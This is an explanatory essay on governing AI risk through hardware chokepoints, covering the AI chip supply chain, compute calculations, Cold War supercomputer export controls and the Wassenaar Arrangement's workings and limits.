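# Hardware chokepoints as a way to control AI risk without political centralization

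## Why control the hardware, and how AI chips are made

The most capable AI systems need a great deal of compute, which means computing power and also the specialized hardware that supplies it. Developers train these systems on thousands of AI chips, which are data-center processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's H100. The chips run together for weeks or months in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Very few firms can make them, so some researchers and officials hope to prevent dangerous AI development at chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain or network with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off.

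Suppose a few people anywhere in the world could build an AI system able to cause a catastrophe. Punishing them afterwards would be too late. Stopping every such group in advance seems to require either an authority strong enough to bind every country or close surveillance of everyone who owns a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued this way about dangerous technologies in general. Both remedies could do great harm. An authority that binds every country is an extreme case of political centralization, in which one government, a small bloc or a world body gains the power to decide for many peoples. If that authority turned bad, nobody outside it could resist. Universal surveillance would work as well against dissidents as against reckless programmers.

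Governments can control dangerous AI through hardware because a small group cannot train a dangerous system without AI chips. If such a system takes thousands of these chips, and a handful of firms make all of them, governments need only control who gets them in bulk and know what happens in the data centers that hold them. Nobody has to read private messages or inspect laptops, and countries can go on disagreeing about everything else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the founding statement of this approach, though it credits Tim Hwang with being among the first to recognize the idea, in 2018. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which builds the kind of systems the paper proposes to govern. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance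 of AI, calls suspicion about this connection healthy.

### From a design to a data center

Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100 and leaves the manufacture to others. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them, attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips, and much of the remainder to chips that Google and Amazon design. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90 percent in 2024, but they counted only data-center GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia sells, and not Google's rival type, the TPU. Design is probably the step that a rich customer can most easily take over from its supplier. Google designs its own chips, and Epoch AI finds that it held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

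A factory then prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in many layers. For the finest layers of the most advanced chips it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a machine bounces light of very short wavelength off a patterned mask and onto the wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines, and it needs a Dutch government licence to export them. EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so even a well-funded rival cannot enter the market quickly. ASML sold 535 machines of all kinds in 2025, had sales of €32.7 billion, and ended the year with €38.8 billion of orders still to fill, according to its *Strategic report*. It also depends on 5,100 suppliers. Some analysts think that chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently.

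Most of the printing happens at TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other firms design and sells none under its own name. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 percent for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research puts TSMC at 73 percent for the same quarter. TSMC's share has been rising, from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026).

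These percentages cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including cheap ones for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. For 10 nanometers and below, Sastry and colleagues cite a TSMC share of about 90 percent in 2020, with Samsung making up the rest. TSMC already manufactures in Arizona and has some twenty factories under construction around the world, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). TSMC will own all of these factories, so the location of chip production may change sooner than its ownership.

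A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it, so an AI chip carries high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Three firms make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the shares sum to 101 because of rounding). These shares can shift quickly, as SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 a year earlier. The Chinese firm CXMT has no listed share of high-bandwidth memory, but over the same year its share of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory chips used to build the stacks, rose from 4 to 10 percent. Makers of advanced memory also use ASML's EUV machines.

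Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base so that they work as one unit. TSMC also does this work, and Counterpoint Research lists the tight supply of advanced packaging among the reasons for TSMC's large share.

Finished chips go into servers, and data centers hold thousands of these servers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though it could not count every owner. The same five companies accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most AI developers rent their chips from companies like these and use them remotely. Large data centers are hard to overlook. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling,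 and a large data center can cost several billion dollars.

The supply chain therefore runs through the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. None of the four could make an H100 alone, and each could stop or badly slow its production. This is part of the appeal of hardware controls for people who fear a single world authority, because several countries start out with the power to refuse. But the five big owners of the finished chips are all American.

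### Why compute, rather than data, algorithms or people

Controlling hardware can reduce AI risk only if an AI system's abilities depend on hardware. Sastry and colleagues argue that they do, based on trends since 2010. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on ever larger clusters of chips. They kept spending because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows. Scaling laws are less reliable for predicting particular abilities, some of which seem to appear suddenly, so a regulator may know exactly how large a training run is and still not know what the finished model can do.

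Most products face regulation at the point of sale or use. The reason to control AI models earlier, during training, is that training is the last stage at which the amount of hardware needed helps the regulator. One copy of a trained model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, and an outsider has little chance of finding them. Copies spread when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or when a thief steals them. The copies also don't reliably keep their safety features. With one GPU and $200, researchers removed them from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published.

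Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. The first is detectability. Training at the frontier takes thousands of chips in one place, with heavy power use and cooling, and most large data centers are easy to spot on satellite images. They add that builders could hide some underground or inside other industrial sites. Finding a data center also does not reveal what it is running, because most handle plenty of work unrelated to AI. To learn that, the owner has to monitor the machines and report.

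Compute is also excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. Whoever physically holds a chip can unplug it, and while one user occupies a chip, no one else can use it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who downloads them can easily copy them. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

The third property is quantifiability. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections to other chips, so they can write rules with numerical thresholds. Nobody has a comparable measure of researchers' talent, and free societies rightly limit how far a state may track or direct researchers.

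The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, strengthens the other three. A regulator who wants to know where the chips went can start with a few sellers, and a state that wants to withhold them needs the cooperation of a few firms. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent no better than "medium" on any of them. These ratings are their own judgments, not measurements.

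Because of these properties, compute could give a regulator three capacities. Visibility is the ability to see who develops and uses advanced AI. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute and report them, or governments could keep an international register of AI chips. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom. A government might subsidize chips for medical research or for universities that cannot afford them, or several governments might buy a large reserve of compute and release it faster or slower to set the field's pace. Enforcement is the ability to act when somebody breaks a rule, for instance by cutting a developer off from rented chips. More speculative versions would build limits into the hardware, for instance by making chips that connect at high speed to only a few others, so that nobody could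 assemble them into a large cluster. The authors disagreed about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

Sastry and colleagues also count centralized control over large amounts of compute among the serious risks of their own proposal, since economies and politics increasingly depend on it. Companies might capture the regulator, and a remote off-switch in every chip would be a target for attackers. History also offers many cases in which concentrated power entrenched inequality and crushed dissent. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) write that "some things are better ungoverned."

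As safeguards, Sastry and colleagues propose leaving consumer hardware and small clusters alone, to protect privacy, and restricting use only where the harm would be too great to put right afterwards. They would also have regulators review the controls regularly and accept legal checks. These safeguards would restrain a regulator, but they don't settle who the regulator is. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for governments, company leaders, standard-setting bodies and international coalitions alike, which is sensible in a survey of options but leaves open whether control would be centralized. One mechanism they describe, multiparty control, bears directly on that question. Several parties would share a cryptographic "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, so that none could decide alone. Nobody had built such a system when they wrote.

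### Measuring compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. The speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs in a second. An H100 reaches about 10^15 a second at peak, when it works with numbers 16 bits long. In a real training run chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 30 percent of peak is a reasonable working assumption. That leaves roughly 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, which gives a simple conversion:

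training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 3 × 10^14)

A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes 10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 3 × 10^14), or about 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, a little over a year. The times for other sizes, assuming the same 30 percent, are below.

| Size of the run | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | 39 days | 3.9 days | 9 hours | under 1 hour |
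| 10^25 FLOP | 10.6 years | 386 days | 39 days | 3.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 106 years | 10.6 years | 386 days | 39 days |

The bottom row shows why controlling hardware appeals to people. A group with a hundred chips could not finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a lifetime. The top row shows a limit of this approach. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any earlier method, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A hundred H100s could do that in under six weeks. They would cost $2.5 million at the $25,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, and they would draw roughly 130 kilowatts, too little to stand out anywhere. If a specialized model of that size could help somebody design a pathogen, controls on large clusters would not cover it, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

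Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. By that measure, Nvidia's older A100 counts for about a third of an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910B for slightly more than a third. The unit is a bit rough, because a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and the task. The world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At the working rate above, that stock could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over six hours.

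US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations at half the length, so its TPP stays the same. TPP describes a single chip and doesn't measure how many chips a buyer has or what the buyer does with them.

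### Three questions for any control

A strict hardware control can still fail to reach dangerous development. Developers may stay below the threshold, work in a country outside the regime, or buy smuggled chips. They may also avoid training altogether by running a stolen model on a few dozen machines.

Hardware controls require someone to decide which buyers get chips and which training runs may go ahead. That power could belong to one government, a bloc, a company such as ASML or TSMC, or several parties that each have a veto. It also matters what else the holder can do with it, since a state that can withhold chips for safety reasons can also withhold them in a trade dispute.

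Hardware controls weaken over time. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware lower the compute that a given ability requires, and a fixed limit becomes a smaller share of the world's chips as the stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has multiplied by about 3.3 a year since 2022. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents was about 0.7 percent of the stock in January 2026 and would be 0.2 percent a year later at that pace. Controls also give the people they exclude a reason to escape them. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China strengthens the incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement. That would be extremely hard, but success would create a second source of chips and leave much less to control. Stricter rules may therefore reach further at first but not last as long.

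## Supercomputer export limits from the Cold War to the 2000s

Western governments began to restrict the spread of computing power decades before anyone proposed doing so for AI. They used export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. From 1949 the United States and its allies aligned these controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which tried to keep goods of military value out of the Soviet bloc. In CoCom's last years, its seventeen members were Japan, Australia and most of the NATO countries.

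### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

CoCom was based on a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty. Its members decided by unanimous consent, so each could block another's exports. They kept lists of nuclear equipment, weapons and industrial goods, and revised them every few years. Supercomputers and semiconductors were on the industrial list because they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

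Each government enforced the lists at home, some of them loosely. CoCom had fourteen staff in the 1980s and no power to punish anyone. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by supplying the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled milling machines for making propellers. The US government said these machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. The Japanese government and the US House of Representatives moved to sanction Toshiba, but they could not get the machines back. Norwegian police investigating the sale then learned that a French firm, Forest-Liné, had sold the Soviet Union machinery for making aircraft fuselages and turbine blades.

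The United States had one of seventeen votes in CoCom but much more influence than that. Under a 1951 US law, allies that traded with communist countries risked losing American aid, and American officials also controlled the re-export of American goods from allied countries. European governments complained that Washington delayed their firms' sales while approving similar American ones.

CoCom worked better for supercomputers. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged that control of these machines had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few cases of a hostile country secretly obtaining and using one. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) told the US Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that only a few supercomputers existed before the 1990s and that American firms made almost all of them. The Soviet Union also struggled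 to build substitutes. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper with Russian co-authors, reported that Soviet and Russian factories had not managed to reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western factories were putting over a million on a chip.

### Limits set by a performance number

Until the mid-1980s the United States required a licence for nearly every computer sold to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical because manufacturers around the world sold millions of them through many channels. In January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for models such as the IBM PC-XT. From then on officials had to draw a line between ordinary computers and supercomputers.

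Japanese firms had begun to compete with American ones, so in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1990 CoCom adopted a general measure of speed, composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It combined the speed of a machine's processors with the length of the numbers they handled, much as TPP does for AI chips today, and exporters could calculate it from the hardware alone. In 1991 the United States and Japan set the limit at 195 MTOPS, a little above the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer.

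Japan had some power under this agreement. Each government had thirty days to review the other's licence applications, and when the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan objected and the new limit was 1,500. In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers according to how much it worried about them. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. The third tier had about fifty countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel.

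The table compares the American export limits for Russia and China with the performance of ordinary hardware. The hardware figures come from Goodman and colleagues, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO).

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary hardware at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1992 | 195 | Silicon Graphics workstations exceeded the limit by early 1993 |
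| February 1994 | 1,500 | Widely available multiprocessor machines: 4,000–5,000 by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | Forecast for such machines: 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) | Clusters of ordinary parts: up to about 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Clusters: still about 70,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000–4,000 |
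| January 2001 | 85,000 | Eight-chip computers: about 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One Itanium chip: 6,500; a popular 32-chip server: 190,000 |

The export limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit for a supercomputer.

The measure itself also went out of date. MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that the actual performance of computers could differ from their ratings by a factor of two. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary agreement that succeeded CoCom, approved replacing MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, a weighted count of the additions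 and multiplications a computer can do each second on numbers of 64 bits or more.

### What makes a computer controllable

The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned *Building on the Basics* from CISAC, a Stanford University research center, to find out where the limit should be. Goodman and colleagues reasoned that export limits make sense only if some important military problems require a powerful computer, some hostile country is capable of working on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible.

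This reasoning gives a lower and an upper bound for the limit. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control or that the target countries already have. Any limit below it would burden exporters without stopping anyone. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding of the remaining military applications. In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The upper bound was about 7,000, where a group of weapons research applications began. A group of applications for military operations began at 10,000.

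The study projected that the lower bound would pass 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and 16,000 before the end of the decade, putting more and more applications within everyone's reach. It also noted that better algorithms reduce the computing power a given problem needs. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, which was below the 1994 limit.

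Controllability here means how well governments and sellers can keep track of a machine and decide who gets it. It is highest when a computer is large, expensive, sold in small numbers by its manufacturer, and hard to upgrade or build from parts. Goodman and colleagues thought that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch. By then the first buyers are replacing it, and the manufacturer no longer knows where the old machines go.

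GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that these computers had become uncontrollable. The study gave no estimate of what control would cost, and it put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO found that subsidiaries of American firms dominated the overseas market and that Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to America's. Countries in the third tier could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The government therefore gave up some control in 1996 that it could probably have kept for a while.

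Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, because exporters now decided for themselves whether a customer was civilian or military. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Hong Kong distributor sold another American computer without a licence, and it ended up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. American inspectors could visit exported computers in some countries, but China did not admit them until 1998, and visits could confirm only where a computer was, not what it was doing.

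Two years later GAO called the whole system ineffective, because people could now build powerful computers by linking uncontrolled ones. Officials had chosen 28,000 MTOPS for the August 2000 limit because the industry expected an eight-chip computer of 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. A four-chip computer of about 24,000 MTOPS was due even sooner, and most buyers in China or Russia could import it without a licence. Two of these computers linked together would have a combined rating of about 48,000, well above the limit. A combined rating overstates what a cluster can do, since data travels more slowly between computers than inside one, but builders had already made clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. One research center in India, a third-tier country, had its own cluster.

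These findings are compatible with GAO's earlier doubts, because in 1998 the auditors looked mainly at complete computers, which few firms sold. Building a cluster took only ordinary processors and the skill to connect them. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that experts in China and India had this skill, but that clusters were harder to run than to build.

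Officials paid much less attention to which computers were dangerous. The president's report on the August 2000 limit discussed 22 military applications, although an earlier study for the government had listed 172 that ran on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) and *Export Controls* (2002) made similar objections to the next two increases. Some of the worst uses also did not require supercomputers. In 1998 the Department of Energy concluded that a country new to nuclear weapons could design simple ones on personal computers, and that supercomputers would help China's more advanced program the most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending the computer controls, but an act of Congress required him to keep them.

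### The same criteria applied to AI chips

The United States turned back toward strict controls in October 2022, when it restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking technology to China. Allen (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes this as reversing nearly thirty years of trade policy. Officials have again had to rewrite fixed technical limits as the technology outpaced them, according to the Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*. But the new limits apply to individual chips, while the old ones applied to complete computers, so comparing the two means considering both the chip and the data center.

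An AI chip is too small for its size to make smuggling difficult. Goodman, Levin and colleagues warned in 1994 that a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds of ordinary processors. It could also hold several H100s. A large data center is easier to find than any 1990s supercomputer because it draws so much power. A smuggler could therefore carry a cluster across a border in pieces but would have trouble hiding it once it was running.

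Traditional supercomputers also cost tens of millions of dollars each, so only governments and large institutions bought them. But a small company can afford one H100 now and more later. Cost is a barrier only for projects that need thousands of chips; 10,000 H100s would cost about $250 million.

The comparison with supercomputers is weakest on sales volume. The Stanford study estimated that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, and AI chips now number in the millions. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, which helps. For the rest, CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, proposed a chip registry and random inspections, much like the visits to supercomputers in the 1990s. CNAS also warned that regulators cannot always distinguish data-center chips from those in consumer products. Officials had the same trouble in the early 1990s,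 when workstation makers were classed as supercomputer companies. The H100 came out in 2022, so if the two-year rule holds for chips, many of the first ones are already changing owners.

AI clusters also consist of separate parts, and a buyer who cannot get the best chips can connect a larger number of weaker ones, with some loss of efficiency. TPP rates a single chip, so, like MTOPS, it misses the combined performance of many chips connected together. In 2000, however, the parts were ordinary PC processors, which no government could have withheld without severely damaging the computer trade. Frontier AI clusters are built mostly from specialized chips, which a government can restrict without affecting most consumers.

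The strongest reason to expect export controls to work better this time is the small number of manufacturers. In the 1990s dozens of firms sold personal computers, and buyers anywhere could get the processors inside them. Advanced AI chips depend on a handful of firms, such as TSMC and ASML. The Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade policy, calls the United States and Taiwan the world's strongest chokepoints for the most advanced chips. An EUV machine meets the 1995 criteria better than a supercomputer did because it is huge and very expensive, only ASML sells it, to a few known customers, and nobody can assemble one from ordinary parts.

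Dallas (2024), writing for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues that market shares and the lack of foreign suppliers are now less reliable measures of American power over a supply chain, and that policymakers who trust them may become overconfident. The supercomputer record gives his warning some support. In 1998 GAO still found few unrestricted foreign sellers of powerful computers, but within two years people were building such machines without those sellers.

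## The Wassenaar Arrangement

By the end of the Cold War, CoCom's members no longer wanted a regime aimed at the East. In November 1993 they agreed to close it and design a successor, and in 1995 they brought Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia into the talks. In July 1996, 33 countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the suburb of The Hague where they had negotiated it. It now has 42 members, according to its *About Us* page. They include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Taiwan.

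Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep shared lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each controls its own exports of them. This is probably the closest existing model for coordination between countries without a central authority.

### Shared lists and national licences

In the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), members promise to control everything on two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries, from tanks to ammunition. The dual-use list has nine categories, including electronics and computers, and marks some items as sensitive or very sensitive.

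Each government then decides under its own law whether to license a sale. If Germany refuses to license a machine for some buyer, Italy may license the same machine for that buyer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organization, notes that Wassenaar has no rule against this undercutting. For items marked sensitive, Italy must tell the other members within 60 days of approving a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years. It doesn't have to explain its decision or cancel the sale.

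Members also report the licences they refuse and, for sensitive items, the ones they grant. These reports cover only exports to non-members, so members learn about each other's sensitive sales to China but not to Russia, which is a member.

Nobody punishes a member that ignores the lists. The Arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna, and its plenary, a yearly meeting of all the members, makes every decision by consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018) leaves the judgment of how sensitive a sale is "entirely within national responsibility" and treats inspections at the buyer's site as voluntary. In a footnote to the founding text, France, Russia and Ukraine described the dual-use list as a reference to help them select goods, which is a weaker commitment than controlling everything on it.

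This design leaves very little central power for anyone to abuse. Unlike in CoCom, no member can block another's exports. The founding text also rules out directing the Arrangement against any state or group of states. Anyone who took control of the secretariat would gain access to confidential documents but no authority over exports.

### How an item gets on the list

A member government proposes a new control list entry or a change to an existing one. Specialists from the member countries negotiate the wording in the Experts Group. They try to describe the item by measurable properties, so that an exporter in one country and a licensing officer in another agree on whether it is controlled. The members' selection criteria include whether countries outside the Arrangement already supply the item, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether it can be clearly specified.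 Goodman and colleagues asked similar questions about supercomputers in 1995. The plenary, usually in December, then adopts the change if no member objects, and each member writes it into its own law.

The same procedure can loosen controls. The energy density above which battery cells need a licence recently rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). In 2025 the members also removed controls on underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. These corrections matter because out-of-date limits did much to weaken the supercomputer controls.

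The procedure is slow, however. The European Union copies Wassenaar's changes into its own list about once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) brought the changes that members agreed in December 2024 into EU law in November 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, the world's stock of AI compute roughly triples in eleven months. Those eleven months don't include the time that specialists spend negotiating an entry.

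### The dispute over intrusion software

In December 2013 the members added an entry on intrusion software. European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling governments tools for secretly reading the contents of people's phones and computers, and security researchers had found such tools on the devices of activists and journalists. The members wanted to be able to refuse licences for sales to repressive regimes.

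The entry defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the software itself.

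Security researchers objected that this description also fitted their own work. They often prove that a flaw in a program is real by writing code that uses it to run outside instructions. Companies also pay testers to break into their networks, using products that generate and deliver such code. Wassenaar's lists exempt technology in the public domain, so a researcher could publish a flaw without a licence, even though criminals could read it, but might need a licence to describe it privately to a foreign manufacturer who could fix it.

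In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the entry and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. The department dropped its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members changed the entry on intrusion software in three ways. They replaced the wording about operating and communicating with such software with the narrower "command and control." They also exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and software that only delivers authorized updates. The United States began to apply the revised entry in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed to the original one.

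*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), an Oxford doctoral thesis, identifies three assumptions behind cooperation on export controls. Governments must know whom to direct the controls against, be able to control the transfer of technology, and be able to define the items. The 2013 entry on intrusion software was poorly defined at first, because attackers and defenders use the same methods. An AI chip is easier to define because its speed can be measured. Rules about AI training methods or trained models would have the same problem as the 2013 entry.

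The dispute also shows an advantage of national discretion. EU countries had already adopted the flawed entry, but no central body could make the United States apply it. The US refusal gave researchers time to explain the problem and gave the other members a reason to reopen the text.

### One member's veto

Russia and Ukraine are both members, so since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 the members have disagreed about whom to direct controls against. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, reports that a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions to the lists. Russia has an obvious motive, because EU sanctions ban exports to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list, which copies Wassenaar's. By agreeing to a new entry, Russia would help to extend an embargo on itself.

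Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, a commentary by a trade lawyer, writes that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since 2022. The plenary records show that this is too strong, though the members did very little about semiconductors:

- **2022:** The members met for the first time since 2019, because of the pandemic. They updated the controls on high-performance computers and added controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).
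- **2023:** The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) lists new controls on equipment for producing "certain electronic components." This is the nearest that any of the four plenaries came to a new control on chipmaking.
- **2024:** They added controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders for 3D printing. For semiconductors they only clarified an existing entry, on wafers with an added crystal layer, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) records.
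- **2025:** They revised entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic materials. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names no semiconductor item. It schedules the next plenary for December 2026.

The chairs' statements are summaries, so they may leave out small changes to chip entries. They are very unlikely to have left out a general control on AI chips, though, because the EU had to write its own outside the Arrangement. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders rely on reports about who blocked what. Even a 2024 European Commission policy paper cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

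China is not a member, so it has not promised to control its exports of chips or chipmaking machines, and it receives no notice of sales that members refuse. Admitting a new member requires everyone's consent, so any one country could keep China out. If China did join, it could veto every later change. A consensus body that wants to control AI hardware therefore has to either leave a major producer outside its rules or let that producer block changes to them.

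### Controls without consensus

Russia's veto can keep an item off the shared list, but it can't stop a member from controlling that item under its own laws. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national controls on emerging technologies, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *EU updates dual-use control list*, which warns that these lists may differ. EU law reduces this problem a little by allowing one EU country to require a licence for goods that appear only on another's national list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

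The United States took a different route on 6 September 2024, when it issued a rule covering quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment, 3D-printing equipment for metals, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Under the rule, American exporters need a licence to send most of these items anywhere in the world, even to Australia, Canada or Britain, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. But they need no licence for a country with "equivalent national controls" on the same item, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls, Including for Quantum, Chips* (2024).

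The US government decides item by item which countries qualify and publishes the results in a table. Among countries that don't qualify, officials normally approve sales to close partners and refuse sales to China and Russia, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*. They judge sales to the remaining countries case by case.

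The rule gives other governments a reason to copy American controls without a treaty, since their companies then get easier access to American equipment. Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) calls this a plurilateral framework, meaning one that the United States and its allies agree on outside the established regimes. The law firm Dorsey's *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls* (2024) suggests that it may mark a lasting turn away from those regimes. Every country still writes its own law, but the United States alone judges whether that law is good enough, a power no member has under Wassenaar.

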